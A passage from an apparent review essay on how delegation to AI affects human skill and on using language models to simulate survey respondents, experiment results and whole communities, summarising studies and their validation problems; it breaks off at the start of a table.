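
When delegation responds to results, however, Huang and Vishnoi prove that the only stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and full delegation with no skill. People who start above a certain level of delegation end up reliant on the AI, while those who start below it keep learning. This threshold is lower for less skilled people, so beginners are most at risk. The fall to zero skill is a simplification, because the main analysis assumes that someone who never practises has no skill. With a higher floor, skill falls to that floor instead.

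### One planning officer on each side of the threshold

Suppose two planning officers, Ana and Ben, both have a skill of 0.4. Ana starts by giving 30% of her cases to an AI and Ben gives it 15%. With the paper's default values (θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3, Δ = 2), the threshold at their skill is about 24%. Solving the equations step by step gives the following:

| Time | Ana's skill | Ana delegates | Ana's loss | Ben's skill | Ben delegates | Ben's loss | Loss without AI |
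|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 15% | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.48 | 18% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.29 | 0.54 | 17% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.67 | 8% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.11 | almost 100% | 0.25 | 0.83 | under 1% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The unit of time depends on how fast people learn, so it could be a month or several years.

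Both officers delegate more at first, because the AI is better than they are. Ben still practises enough for his skill to pass 0.5 soon after time 1. From then on his own work is better than the AI's, so he delegates less and learns faster. Ana's skill peaks at about 0.43 and never reaches the AI's level, so she keeps delegating more and practising less.

Ana's loss never rises above its starting value and ends clearly lower, so if she judged only by her results, she would conclude that the AI had helped her. The harm appears only when she is compared with the officer she would have become without the AI, and nobody can observe that officer.

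A second theorem shows that for anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI, there is a crossing time after which delegation always gives a higher loss than working without AI. This time is no later than when the unaided person would have matched the AI, which is time 0.74 in this example. For both Ana and Ben, the crossing time is about 0.25. If the AI has a quality of 0.9, the unaided officer would not match it until time 10.9, so the apparent benefit of delegation can last much longer.

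A better AI also lowers the threshold. If θₐ were 0.8, the threshold at a skill of 0.4 would be at most 11%, and Ben would become reliant too. Huang and Vishnoi suggest making delegation less attractive, for example by adding friction. If delegating a case felt to Ana like an additional loss of 0.11, the threshold would rise to 43% and she would keep her skill.

### What the theorems take for granted

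The second theorem depends heavily on the assumption that practice without AI always brings a person's skill towards 1, so that the person eventually overtakes any imperfect AI. If planning officers could never get beyond 0.7 however much they practised, and the AI were at 0.8, full delegation would always give a lower loss, even though the officers' skill would still decline.

Huang and Vishnoi also add random noise, use other measures of loss, give people two skills instead of one, and let them misjudge the AI. The same two outcomes appear in each case. If people learn from reading the AI's answers, those who become reliant keep some skill. The feedback weakens when the AI needs a skilled user to produce good results, and disappears if its work is only as good as the user's own.

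In all these versions, people adjust how much they delegate according to results. A council might instead set the AI's share of its planning officers' cases at 30%. Delegation is then fixed, and in that case skill declines without any threshold. Whether the threshold exists for planning officers may therefore depend on who decides how much to delegate.

### A thousand simulated people with an AI

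*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) uses an agent-based model with 1,000 actors, built in the modelling software NetLogo. Each actor has six skills, scored from 0 to 1, and receives random tasks that need some of them. Doing a task alone improves the relevant skills almost 50 times as fast as doing it with AI, and repeated AI use also makes those skills decline. The actors first work without AI, then with it, and finally with AI on harder and less familiar tasks. From time to time, the program switches the AI off to test what they can still do alone.

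The paper mainly tests four measures of how people and AI work together. For example, a person might diagnose 70% of faults correctly, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%.

- The amplification index compares the team with its better member: (0.92 − 0.80)/0.80, or about 0.15. Above zero, the team beats both the person and the AI.
- The dependency ratio is the AI's score divided by the team's, here 0.87.
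- The human reliance index is 1 minus the dependency ratio, here 0.13.
- The drift rate is the change in the person's unaided score per unit of time.

Di Santi and Florida compared actors who always used the AI, hardly used it, or used it about half the time, with 20 runs for each setting. Those who always used it kept very little skill and matched the AI's score. Those who hardly used it kept the most skill but scored far below the AI. In the setting most favourable to preserving skill, those who used it about half the time kept a moderate amount and came within 3% of the AI's score.

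No team scored higher than its better member, even when the researchers removed the decline in skill, and none did in 2,640 further combinations of settings. This follows from the model's design. When an actor uses the AI, the result is roughly the AI's own score, so a team's average is a mixture of the person's score and the AI's and can't exceed the higher of the two. After the researchers added a term that rewards combining human skill with AI, the amplification index was positive in 556 of 1,215 runs. Di Santi and Florida conclude that amplification depends on how people and AI are combined. This is plausible, but the simulation could hardly have produced any other result.

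The drift rate is meant to measure the loss of skill, but it barely differs between the groups. In the favourable setting, it averages −0.0004 for actors who always use the AI and 0.0001 for the mixed group, while single runs typically vary by almost 0.004. The researchers measured it near the end of each run, when the heavy users may already have had little skill left to lose. A real employer who began testing staff several years after introducing AI could miss a decline for the same reason.

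Di Santi and Florida call the model a "stylized computational testbed" and say it doesn't estimate how fast real people lose skill. The model has a thousand actors, but its main rules link each actor to its tasks and to the AI, not to other actors. It is therefore of little use for studying structural effects that arise when people influence each other.

### Groups that delegate in the face of a shared risk

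In the collective-risk dilemma, a game from experimental economics, people do influence each other. Six players receive 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses what they have left. When all six pay 2 units every round, they reach the target and keep 20 each. But each player would keep more by paying less if the others made up the difference.

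Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) ran this game with people in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. Some played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple programs to play for them, such as one that always pays 2 or one that pays only if the others have paid enough. A third group programmed their own agent. Players who delegated could not step in once the game had begun.

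Eight of the 12 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that chose a program and seven of the eight that wrote one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a player who feels betrayed in round four can't retaliate in round five. The numbers are too small to be sure that delegation helped. If it made no difference, a gap this large or larger between the 12 direct groups and the 23 delegating ones would still arise about one time in five. Groups of three people and three agents did hardly better than people alone, with 11 successes out of 16. Individual payoffs were more unequal in every version with agents, and most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

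*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, using an evolutionary model. A population of 100 plays the game repeatedly, and strategies spread as people copy those who earn more. In the model, delegation differs from direct play only in when mistakes happen. Direct players can make mistakes in any round, while people who delegate can make them only beforehand, by choosing the wrong program or setting up their own incorrectly.

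Groups were more successful with ready-made programs than with direct play at error rates up to about 45%, but with self-written programs this held only up to about 16%. In direct play, even rare slips let the strategy of never paying spread quickly and ruin groups. This strategy spreads more slowly with ready-made programs.

The comparison favours delegation from the start, however. At an error rate of 10%, a direct player has a 65% chance of at least one slip in ten rounds, while someone who picks a program has only a 10% chance of picking the wrong one. The wrong program may err in every round, which offsets part of the advantage. Real people might also slip far less often in a simple choice between 0, 2 and 4 than in choosing among programs they don't fully understand. The model can't show which of these errors is more common. It also came after the experiment, so its agreement with the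 higher success of delegating groups isn't a forecast.

Beyond group success, the model predicts that most people who are free to choose will eventually delegate when errors are rare, and that ready-made programs will be more popular than self-written ones. But in the survey, most participants preferred to play for themselves, and those who had written their own program were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made one. Participants stated these preferences after a single game, so they are only weak evidence against a prediction about the long run.

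Results from one game also don't apply to delegation in general. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated, especially if they didn't have to give the dishonest instruction explicitly. Other participants exploited machines they expected to cooperate. A program can help the group by committing its owner to paying a fair share, but it can also let its owner cheat without explicitly telling it to.

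### Showing that something can happen and predicting that it will

Huang and Vishnoi's proof shows that people can keep relying on an AI that harms them in the long term, even when they respond sensibly to short-term results. Ana compares her own work with the AI's correctly at every moment and still loses her skill, so the loss doesn't require bias, laziness or a bad incentive. The proof doesn't show that any actual planning officer is losing skill this way.

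An accurate prediction also requires accurate parameter values. If Ana's unused skill faded half as fast, with Δ at 1 instead of 2, the threshold at her skill would be above 35%. She delegates 30%, so she would end up fully skilled instead of fully reliant. To predict whether helping Ana would harm her, an AI system would have to know Δ to within a factor of two, and the other parameters with similar precision.

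Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate Δ and κ. In each period, a researcher would record the share of tasks a person delegates and the AI's score on the same kind of task. The researcher would also have the person do some randomly chosen tasks without AI, because people who choose which tasks to delegate may keep the easy ones, and their unaided work would then overstate their skill. Changes in skill between periods give an estimate of Δ, and changes in delegation give κ.

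The paper demonstrates the procedure with invented data for one person over four periods of 50 tasks. Skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while delegation rises from 20% to 38%, which gives a Δ of about 2.4 and a κ of about 4.6. These figures show that the procedure works, but they are not evidence about real people.

Some evidence supports the part of the model in which AI assistance can reduce skill. Huang and Vishnoi cite experiments on writing, programming and mathematics in which AI improved people's immediate results but left them with poorer retention or weaker performance once it was gone. But a test after a single course or session can't show whether people then delegate more because they have become less skilled, and the model's threshold depends on that feedback.

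In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users were handing over their judgment. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe risks, which fits the model's assumption that immediate satisfaction drives reliance. For privacy reasons, however, the researchers could study only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone's skill over time. They also point out that losing a skill, such as steering by the stars when satellite navigation is available, need not make people less able to live by their own values.

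Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that most studies ask people whether they use or would use AI for important decisions, instead of observing whether they rely on it. They write that research is "almost entirely absent" on how repeated delegation affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves.

An experiment with new planning officers could test the threshold. Half would work without AI for their first months and half would have it from the start. Then everyone could use it as they liked. If skill simply fades with disuse and everyone later delegates about the same share of their work, the two groups should gradually become equally skilled. If Huang and Vishnoi are right, and early practice takes some officers across the threshold, part of the difference in skill should last, and the groups should also delegate different amounts.

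Even good estimates for individual officers wouldn't be enough to forecast how the profession will change, because new officers learn partly from experienced colleagues. If a council's senior staff have lost their skill, nobody there can teach the new officers. Neither of the two skill models includes teaching, so researchers simulating the profession would have to add it and find data on how much it matters.

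## Language models standing in for individual people

The models of skill loss had almost no data on how real people respond to AI. One cheap substitute is to ask a language model to answer as a particular person would. A simulated town of these stand-ins can hardly be more reliable than the stand-ins themselves, so it helps to know how well each one matches a real person before simulating how they interact. Researchers can test this by asking the person and the model the same questions.

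### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and told it to imitate that person, without showing it the answers it had to predict.

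People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so the participants repeated everything two weeks later. They matched their own earlier survey answers 79.5% of the time. The researchers use this figure as a benchmark, since a simulation can hardly be expected to predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. In the 2024 version of the study, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own, and papers such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates Canadians' reactions to their government's AI strategy, still cite that number. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

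The table shows the new survey results. The second column gives each accuracy divided by 79.5%, calculated the same way as the 85% figure. The third starts from the accuracy of the crudest guess, which gives everyone the most common answer, and shows how much of the gap between that and the participants' own consistency each method closes.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency | Progress beyond the crudest guess |
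|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from age, race, party and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about individuals already scores 75% on this scale, so a figure such as 85% is less impressive than it sounds. By the fairer measure in the third column, the interview gets the model halfway to what is achievable, and a list of demographic facts gets it almost none of the way. This is a problem for cheap simulations, because most of them use only demographic facts.

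The interview helps partly because it contains some of the answers. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview script, but people still mentioned the answer to about one question in ten, and said enough to reasonably infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Models given only a random fifth of each transcript still reached an accuracy of 67.1%.

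Decision trees, a much older technique that splits people into groups by their other answers, did about as well as the best simulation, reaching 72.6%. However, they had to be trained on other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The language model didn't, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to ask about something new.

The simulations did much worse on the games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the game. Adding interviews and surveys did not help. The simulated players stayed too close to whatever earned them the most money. Two hours of conversation apparently reveals much more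 about what people think than about how they act when money is at stake, and forecasting how people will use AI mostly requires predicting how they act.

### Too many average people

A simulation given little information about a person tends to answer as a generic person would. Park and colleagues tested for this, following up on distortions that *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) had reported in 19 comparisons of people with their simulated copies. They had the language model answer the survey with no information about the respondent. Simulations built from demographic facts matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the actual person's answers only 61% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's answers 73% of the time.

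The answers also vary too little. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.70 times that of the real participants for the demographic simulations and 0.87 for those with interviews and surveys. Too little variation can matter a great deal even if the average is right.

Suppose a council wants to know how many of 1,000 residents would file a complaint if an AI decided their planning applications. Each resident's annoyance lies somewhere on a scale, and those who reach 80 complain. The real average is 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and the values follow a bell curve. The simulation gets the average right but shrinks the spread as much as Park and colleagues' simulations did:

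| | Average annoyance | Standard deviation | Residents who complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 50 | 20 | 67 |
| Simulated from interviews and surveys | 50 | 17.4 | 42 |
| Simulated from demographic facts | 50 | 14 | 16 |

If 50 complaints trigger an inquiry, the real council faces an inquiry but neither simulated council does. If residents instead complained as soon as their annoyance reached 40, the demographic simulation would predict too many complaints instead of too few, with 762 compared to the real 691. The council couldn't fix this by simulating more residents, since the extra ones would also be too similar to one another.

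Simulated people are also too consistent in their politics. In the survey, the average correlation between an attitude and a person's ideology was 0.26 for real participants, 0.57 for the demographic simulations and 0.38 for the best simulations. Simulated conservatives, for example, tend to hold fewer liberal opinions than real ones do. A simulated town would therefore exaggerate how often the same residents end up on the same side.

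Errors in the differences between groups are harder to correct because they go in both directions. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated polling estimates the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and shrank them on others. Assigning every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. The errors were larger for people with less education, low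 incomes or no work, and for ethnic minorities. On some questions, the models erased real differences in access to services, which a council would need to know about.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its specially trained model got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data. The result is also compatible with Ratto's finding, since a model may correctly predict that older people trust a service less but not how much less.

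Training on human answers reduces these distortions. Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model on other participants' interviews and answers, and it reached 75.2% accuracy on the survey. Across eight kinds of distortion, it also closed a median of 69% of the gap between the demographic simulations and the real participants, compared with 53.5% for Claude when given interviews and surveys. Neither model made the simulated players in the economic games more lifelike, and the trained model gave away too much instead of too little.

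### Familiar questions, new questions and new wording

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes an attempt by Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, to build the best simulated poll it could. Verasight drew 1,000 profiles from American census records and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each possible answer to 16 political questions.

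The simulated poll was off by 2.1 percentage points on Donald Trump's approval rating and by 1.8 on voting intentions for Congress, about as close as a second real poll would have come. It was off by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training data ended. The average error was 6.6 points and barely changed when the researchers raised the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000.

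Morris and colleagues attribute the pattern to how strongly party loyalty determines the answer. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, and thousands of published polls contain that relationship. These factors predict much less about answers to a question on which people have no settled view. In an earlier and simpler test with GPT-4o-mini, the company asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The simulation put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. There would be even less polling on a question about AI deciding planning applications.

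The simulated poll made both Democrats and Republicans too moderate, pulling each party's answers towards an even split, whereas Pew found exaggerated differences. A user therefore can't apply a standard correction, because the direction of the error depends on the model, the instructions and the question.

Changing only the instructions can noticeably change the results. When Morris and colleagues told the model to reason step by step about each person before answering, the average error fell from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. In their earlier tests, adding more information about each respondent improved the answers to some questions and worsened the answers to others. Results also depend on the model. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 narrowed the spread of answers, but GPT-4o, the older model they tried for comparison, hardly did.

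Stability over time isn't evidence of accuracy either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research blog, describes a test in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues asked people about plant-based meat in three successive weeks and produced 21 simulated datasets alongside. The simulated samples could become good at reproducing their own earlier answers without getting equally close to the human ones. A council that got the same number of complaints from two runs of its simulation might wrongly take that as a sign of accuracy.

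### Predicting the results of experiments

An AI forecasting the effects of a new practice needs estimates of what would change more than data on what people think now. Experiments measure such changes as treatment effects, which are the differences between people who receive a treatment and people who don't.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how such a sample would respond to each version of an experiment's material, then estimated the effects by comparing the simulated answers between versions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. The correlation remained high for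 studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't be the only explanation.

A high correlation means that the model could usually tell strong treatments from weak ones, but it could still get the sizes of the effects wrong. Bickley, commenting on the version of the study later published in *Nature*, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If one leaflet really raises support for a policy by 2 points and another by 4, the model might predict 4 and 8. Those predictions would still identify the better leaflet, but they would mislead someone deciding whether leaflets are worth printing. Averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

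In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and the demographic ones by a median factor of 8.2. In one experiment, the demographic simulations produced a statistically significant effect, although the real effect was close to zero and not significant. Five experiments are too few to give a reliable factor, but they suggest that users can't safely halve the predictions, as they could if the factor were always two.

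Newer models do better, at least when asked to estimate a study's effect directly rather than to play individual people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), models read each study's public plan and estimated the effect without web access. The main sample contains 1,459 effects from 36 papers released in 2026, nearly all of them randomised experiments. Each model forecast only results released after its developer's stated cutoff for training data.

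GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. If planning officers' weekly caseloads had a standard deviation of 10, that would be an error of about half a case. Guessing the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's squared errors, which give more weight to big misses, were 47% smaller than those from always predicting no effect, and 62% smaller after adjusting for chance variation in the experiments. The models' 80% ranges contained roughly 80% of the results, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to be further off.

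Vivalt's study provides the strongest evidence so far in this field of foresight from a language model, and it does so by asking the model for a forecast instead of simulating the people. The study doesn't compare the two approaches, but someone who only wants the number may have no reason to simulate a thousand respondents.

Models can also be trained on past experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training, the model's predicted answers were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before the training.

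### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A simulation that predicts people's answers more accurately can still estimate effects less accurately. Suppose 50% of residents support a scheme, and 53% do after reading a leaflet. One simulation predicts 60% and 63%, and another predicts 50% and 56%. The second is closer to the real figures both before and after the leaflet, but it predicts twice the real effect, while the first predicts the effect correctly.

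Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show that this happens in practice. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. They then had three language models answer as each participant. The models' answers were nearly as close to the real ones as the predictions of ordinary regressions fitted to the human data, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error.

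When Li and Ji showed the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers came closer to the real ones, but the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's estimates of what people would do, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A researcher with no experiment to check against would have chosen this version. The three models were small and fairly old (one was GPT-4o-mini), so the errors may be smaller today. Researchers would still need to check effects separately from answers, because that need follows from simple arithmetic.

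The errors were again worst for behaviour. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was almost unrelated to environmental action, with a correlation of 0.11. In the simulations, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the instructions. The simulated answers seem to reflect an assumption that people who are convinced will act. When Li and Ji rewrote three messages to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but those on action followed no clear pattern. In the council's case, a simulation might therefore overestimate how often residents who dislike AI decisions appeal against them.

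Even a perfect forecast of an experiment is a limited guide to widespread delegation, because most experiments, like the tick-size pilot, change things for only some people and can miss what happens when everybody changes. Vivalt's sample includes a study of school phone bans, which apply to whole schools at once, but hardly any experiment covers a whole profession or country.

### Selling simulated voters

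Companies sold simulated voters long before language models existed. In 1960 the Simulmatics Corporation used old opinion polls to sort Americans into 480 types of voter, and estimated for the Democrats how each type would react if John F. Kennedy's Catholicism became the main issue. One simulation used only polls from 1958 or earlier, yet its results correlated at 0.82 with Kennedy's actual share of the vote across the northern states. The researchers wrote the rules for each type themselves, so a sceptical campaign manager could read them and disagree.

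Today's companies replace those rules with a language model. Aaru simulated voters before the 2024 American presidential election and had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead, but Donald Trump won. Many conventional polls also pointed to a close race, so one narrow forecast, right or wrong, is weak evidence about the method. Park has co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of people, and this is a possible conflict of interest in the interview study. Morris and colleagues report that the polling company Gallup is also researching the technology.

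Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. Someone who only wants to forecast an election can reasonably use a model instead of interviewing people, because the vote count will eventually show whether the forecast was right. A simulated poll about what residents think of AI planning has no equivalent result to check it against. Morris and colleagues likewise conclude that simulated samples are predictions and that nobody should report them as measurements of opinion.

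### Predicting an outcome and knowing why it happens

A 2026 position paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, accepts that language models predict many experiments well, including ones newer than their training data, but objects to researchers treating the simulation as evidence of how society works. The same simulated outcome can have three different causes, and a good match with real data doesn't show which one produced it.

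Suppose that 30% of simulated residents appeal after an AI refuses their planning application, and that 30% of real applicants appeal against refusals today. The language model may have read about appeal rates and reproduced a familiar number. The persona may have described a determined homeowner, whom the model then played. Or the figure may have arisen from what the simulation is supposed to represent, such as neighbours comparing their refusals and encouraging each other to appeal.

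The cause hardly matters for predicting next year's appeals under the present system, and using simulations for forecasts or for generating hypotheses is compatible with the position paper. But the cause matters once the system changes. If nearly every council used the same AI, residents might see no point in appealing, or might let their own AI systems file appeals at no cost. A model that had only reproduced a familiar number could keep predicting 30% in either case. Lucas's objection to forecasts based on past habits applies here too, but these habits are inside a language model, where nobody can look them up.

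Language models have already passed tests on new material. GPT-6 Astra could not have read the results that Vivalt asked about, so it probably learned something that carries over from one intervention to another, rather than just memorising findings. But economists have published thousands of studies of cash payments, training courses and reminders, and a new experiment usually resembles some of them. No published study describes a country in which AI decides most planning applications, so the model would have to extrapolate much further, and we can't judge from its record on new experiments how far it can.

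Researchers can test for causes more directly by changing one thing in the simulation and checking whether the result changes as it does in reality. Li and Ji's reversed messages were such a test, and the simulated behaviour largely failed it. For planning, researchers could simulate residents with and without PlanAssist and publish a dated forecast of the change in appeals before the twelve further English authorities start using the tool. They could then compare the forecast with what happens in those authorities and in similar ones without it. They should also include the forecast a language model gives after only reading a description of the plan, because simulating residents adds nothing unless it predicts the change more accurately.

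## Simulated communities of language-model agents, rerun and audited

To study whether residents would talk each other into appealing against a planning refusal, researchers put many language-model agents into a shared world, let each one see part of what the others do, and run the program for several simulated days. Surveying simulated residents one at a time can't show whether they would influence each other this way. The agents stand in for people, unlike the coding agents that Vaid studied as software. A forecast from such a community is useful only if the community behaves like a human one.

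### Twenty-five agents in Smallville

Most of this work follows the example of Smallville, the simulated town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) described in *Generative Agents*. Each of its 25 residents starts with a one-paragraph description of their job and relationships, and the language model behind ChatGPT chooses their actions. The program keeps a list, in plain English, of everything the resident notices. Before each decision, it retrieves the most recent, important and relevant entries, because the full list soon grows too long for the model to process. The model also draws broader conclusions from the entries, which the researchers call reflection, and drafts a daily plan that it can revise as events occur. The program adds these conclusions and plans to the list, so they influence later decisions.

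The researchers wanted the residents to be believable. To test this, they asked residents questions after two simulated days, such as what they would be doing at ten the next morning, or what they would do if their breakfast was burning. A hundred people each watched a replay of one resident's life and ranked five sets of answers. One set came from the complete program, and three came from versions without some or all of the memory, reflection and planning. A paid worker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth in the resident's voice.

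The complete program scored highest, at 29.9 points on a scale similar to chess ratings. It scored 26.9 without reflection and 21.2 without any of the three additions. The human writers scored only 23.0, so a high score means that the judges thought an agent's answers suited the character they had just watched, not that the agent behaves like a person.

To see how the town behaved as a whole, the researchers gave one resident, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party and another the wish to run for mayor. Two days later, 13 of the 25 residents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidate. Five of the 12 invited residents came to the party. Four of those who stayed away said they were interested but had made no plan to go, as real people might. But the researchers had no comparable counts from a real town, and the figures come from a single run.

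The residents also made mistakes, such as walking into an occupied bathroom or a closed shop. A more serious problem for a council is that the residents were too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a networking event, and gradually adopted other people's interests as her own. Park and colleagues suspect that the training that makes language models helpful also made the residents so cooperative. A simulated town of such residents would probably produce too few objections to an AI planning system. The researchers advise designers to use the agents for early prototypes and never as a substitute for asking real people.

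### Ten thousand agents in AgentSociety

*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) expanded the idea to more than 10,000 agents, which work, shop and travel around a realistic city map and have moods and needs such as hunger and safety. Each agent has about 490 interactions a day, but about 466 are requests for information from the map and only nine are messages to other agents.

The researchers used the simulator for five social experiments. These had fewer agents than the headline figure, with 1,000 in the hurricane experiment and 200 in the travel experiment.

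| Experiment | Simulated result | Comparison with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about gun control | 39% of agents became more extreme after ordinary discussion, and 52% after hearing only from their own side | None |
| Angry messages about a real scandal in China | Suspending accounts slowed the messages more than cutting ties between users | General findings of earlier research |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month in Texas | Spending rose and depression fell | Same direction as in a real Texas programme |
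| Hurricane Dorian in Columbia, South Carolina | The share of people travelling fell from 70–90% to about 30%, then recovered | Daily trips over nine days, from location data |
| Campaigns for low-carbon travel in Beijing | All six campaigns reduced emissions | General findings of earlier research |

Only the hurricane experiment compares a simulated curve of trips with a real one. Both curves fall as the storm approaches and rise afterwards, and they differ most around the storm's peak. The researchers rescaled the trips, so the comparison tests the shape of the curve, not the number of trips. The agents also received weather updates, and a one-line rule telling people to stay at home in a storm would have produced a similar dip.

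The basic-income result is even weaker evidence. Most people would guess that an extra $1,000 a month increases spending and reduces depression, so predicting the right direction is not much of a test. A useful forecast would have to include the size of each change. Both real events also took place before the simulations, and the language model's training data may have included accounts of them. Piao and colleagues conclude that the comparisons validate the simulator, but one nine-day curve and two correct directions are far too little evidence for that.

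### How researchers check their simulations

Weak validation is common in this field. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers in which language-model agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgments, typically about whether the simulation looked plausible, and another seven relied mainly on them. In some papers, a language model graded the output of other language models. One person classified all the papers, so a second reader might have counted slightly differently.

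Even when researchers compared simulations with real data, they often tested the wrong thing. Researchers studying how a social network's feed affects its users, for example, might check whether simulated posts read like real ones, when it would be more relevant to check whether agents share posts as often as people do. Closer comparisons often showed clear differences. Agents wrote longer and more polite messages than people, and simulated Reddit users followed others' early likes more readily than real users did.

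Most of the papers also reported only one run, partly because of the cost. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 short interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model. At mid-2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model and $100 with a better one. A researcher who wants to try 10 values for each of two settings, with 10 runs per combination, needs 1,000 runs, which would cost about $5,000 or $100,000 depending on the model.

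### Agents that know what the researcher expects

A larger audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), covers 576 simulations from 350 papers published up to May 2026. Its name is an acronym for six conditions that a simulation of human society should meet. Among the simulations described in enough detail to judge, most had agents with varied profiles (85%), genuine interaction (93%) and lasting memory (84%). Fewer than half avoided steering the agents towards a result (47%), hid the study's aim from them (38%) or compared the outcome with data on real people instead of a simplified theory (36%). Only 14 of the 576 met all six conditions.

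The auditors tested how easily agents could guess a study's aim by showing its instructions to six leading language models, which identified the aim correctly in 65.2% of cases. The figure was 50.8% in an earlier trial with 39 papers and older models, so the problem may be getting worse as models improve. Human participants who guess a hypothesis sometimes act to confirm it, and most of the classic experiments are described in language models' training data. However, a model that can identify the aim when asked may not act on it, so the 65.2% measures how often the risk exists rather than how often it spoiled a result.

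The six models also judged that the instructions pushed agents towards a particular outcome in 50.6% of cases. This figure is a rough estimate, because one model flagged 72% of the instructions and another 27%, and the models' agreement with a human check was moderate. The models tended to count a personality description as steering, although a simulated population needs varied personalities.

The auditors then reran five published experiments with the suspected flaws removed.

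| Experiment | Original design | Redesign | Result of the redesign |
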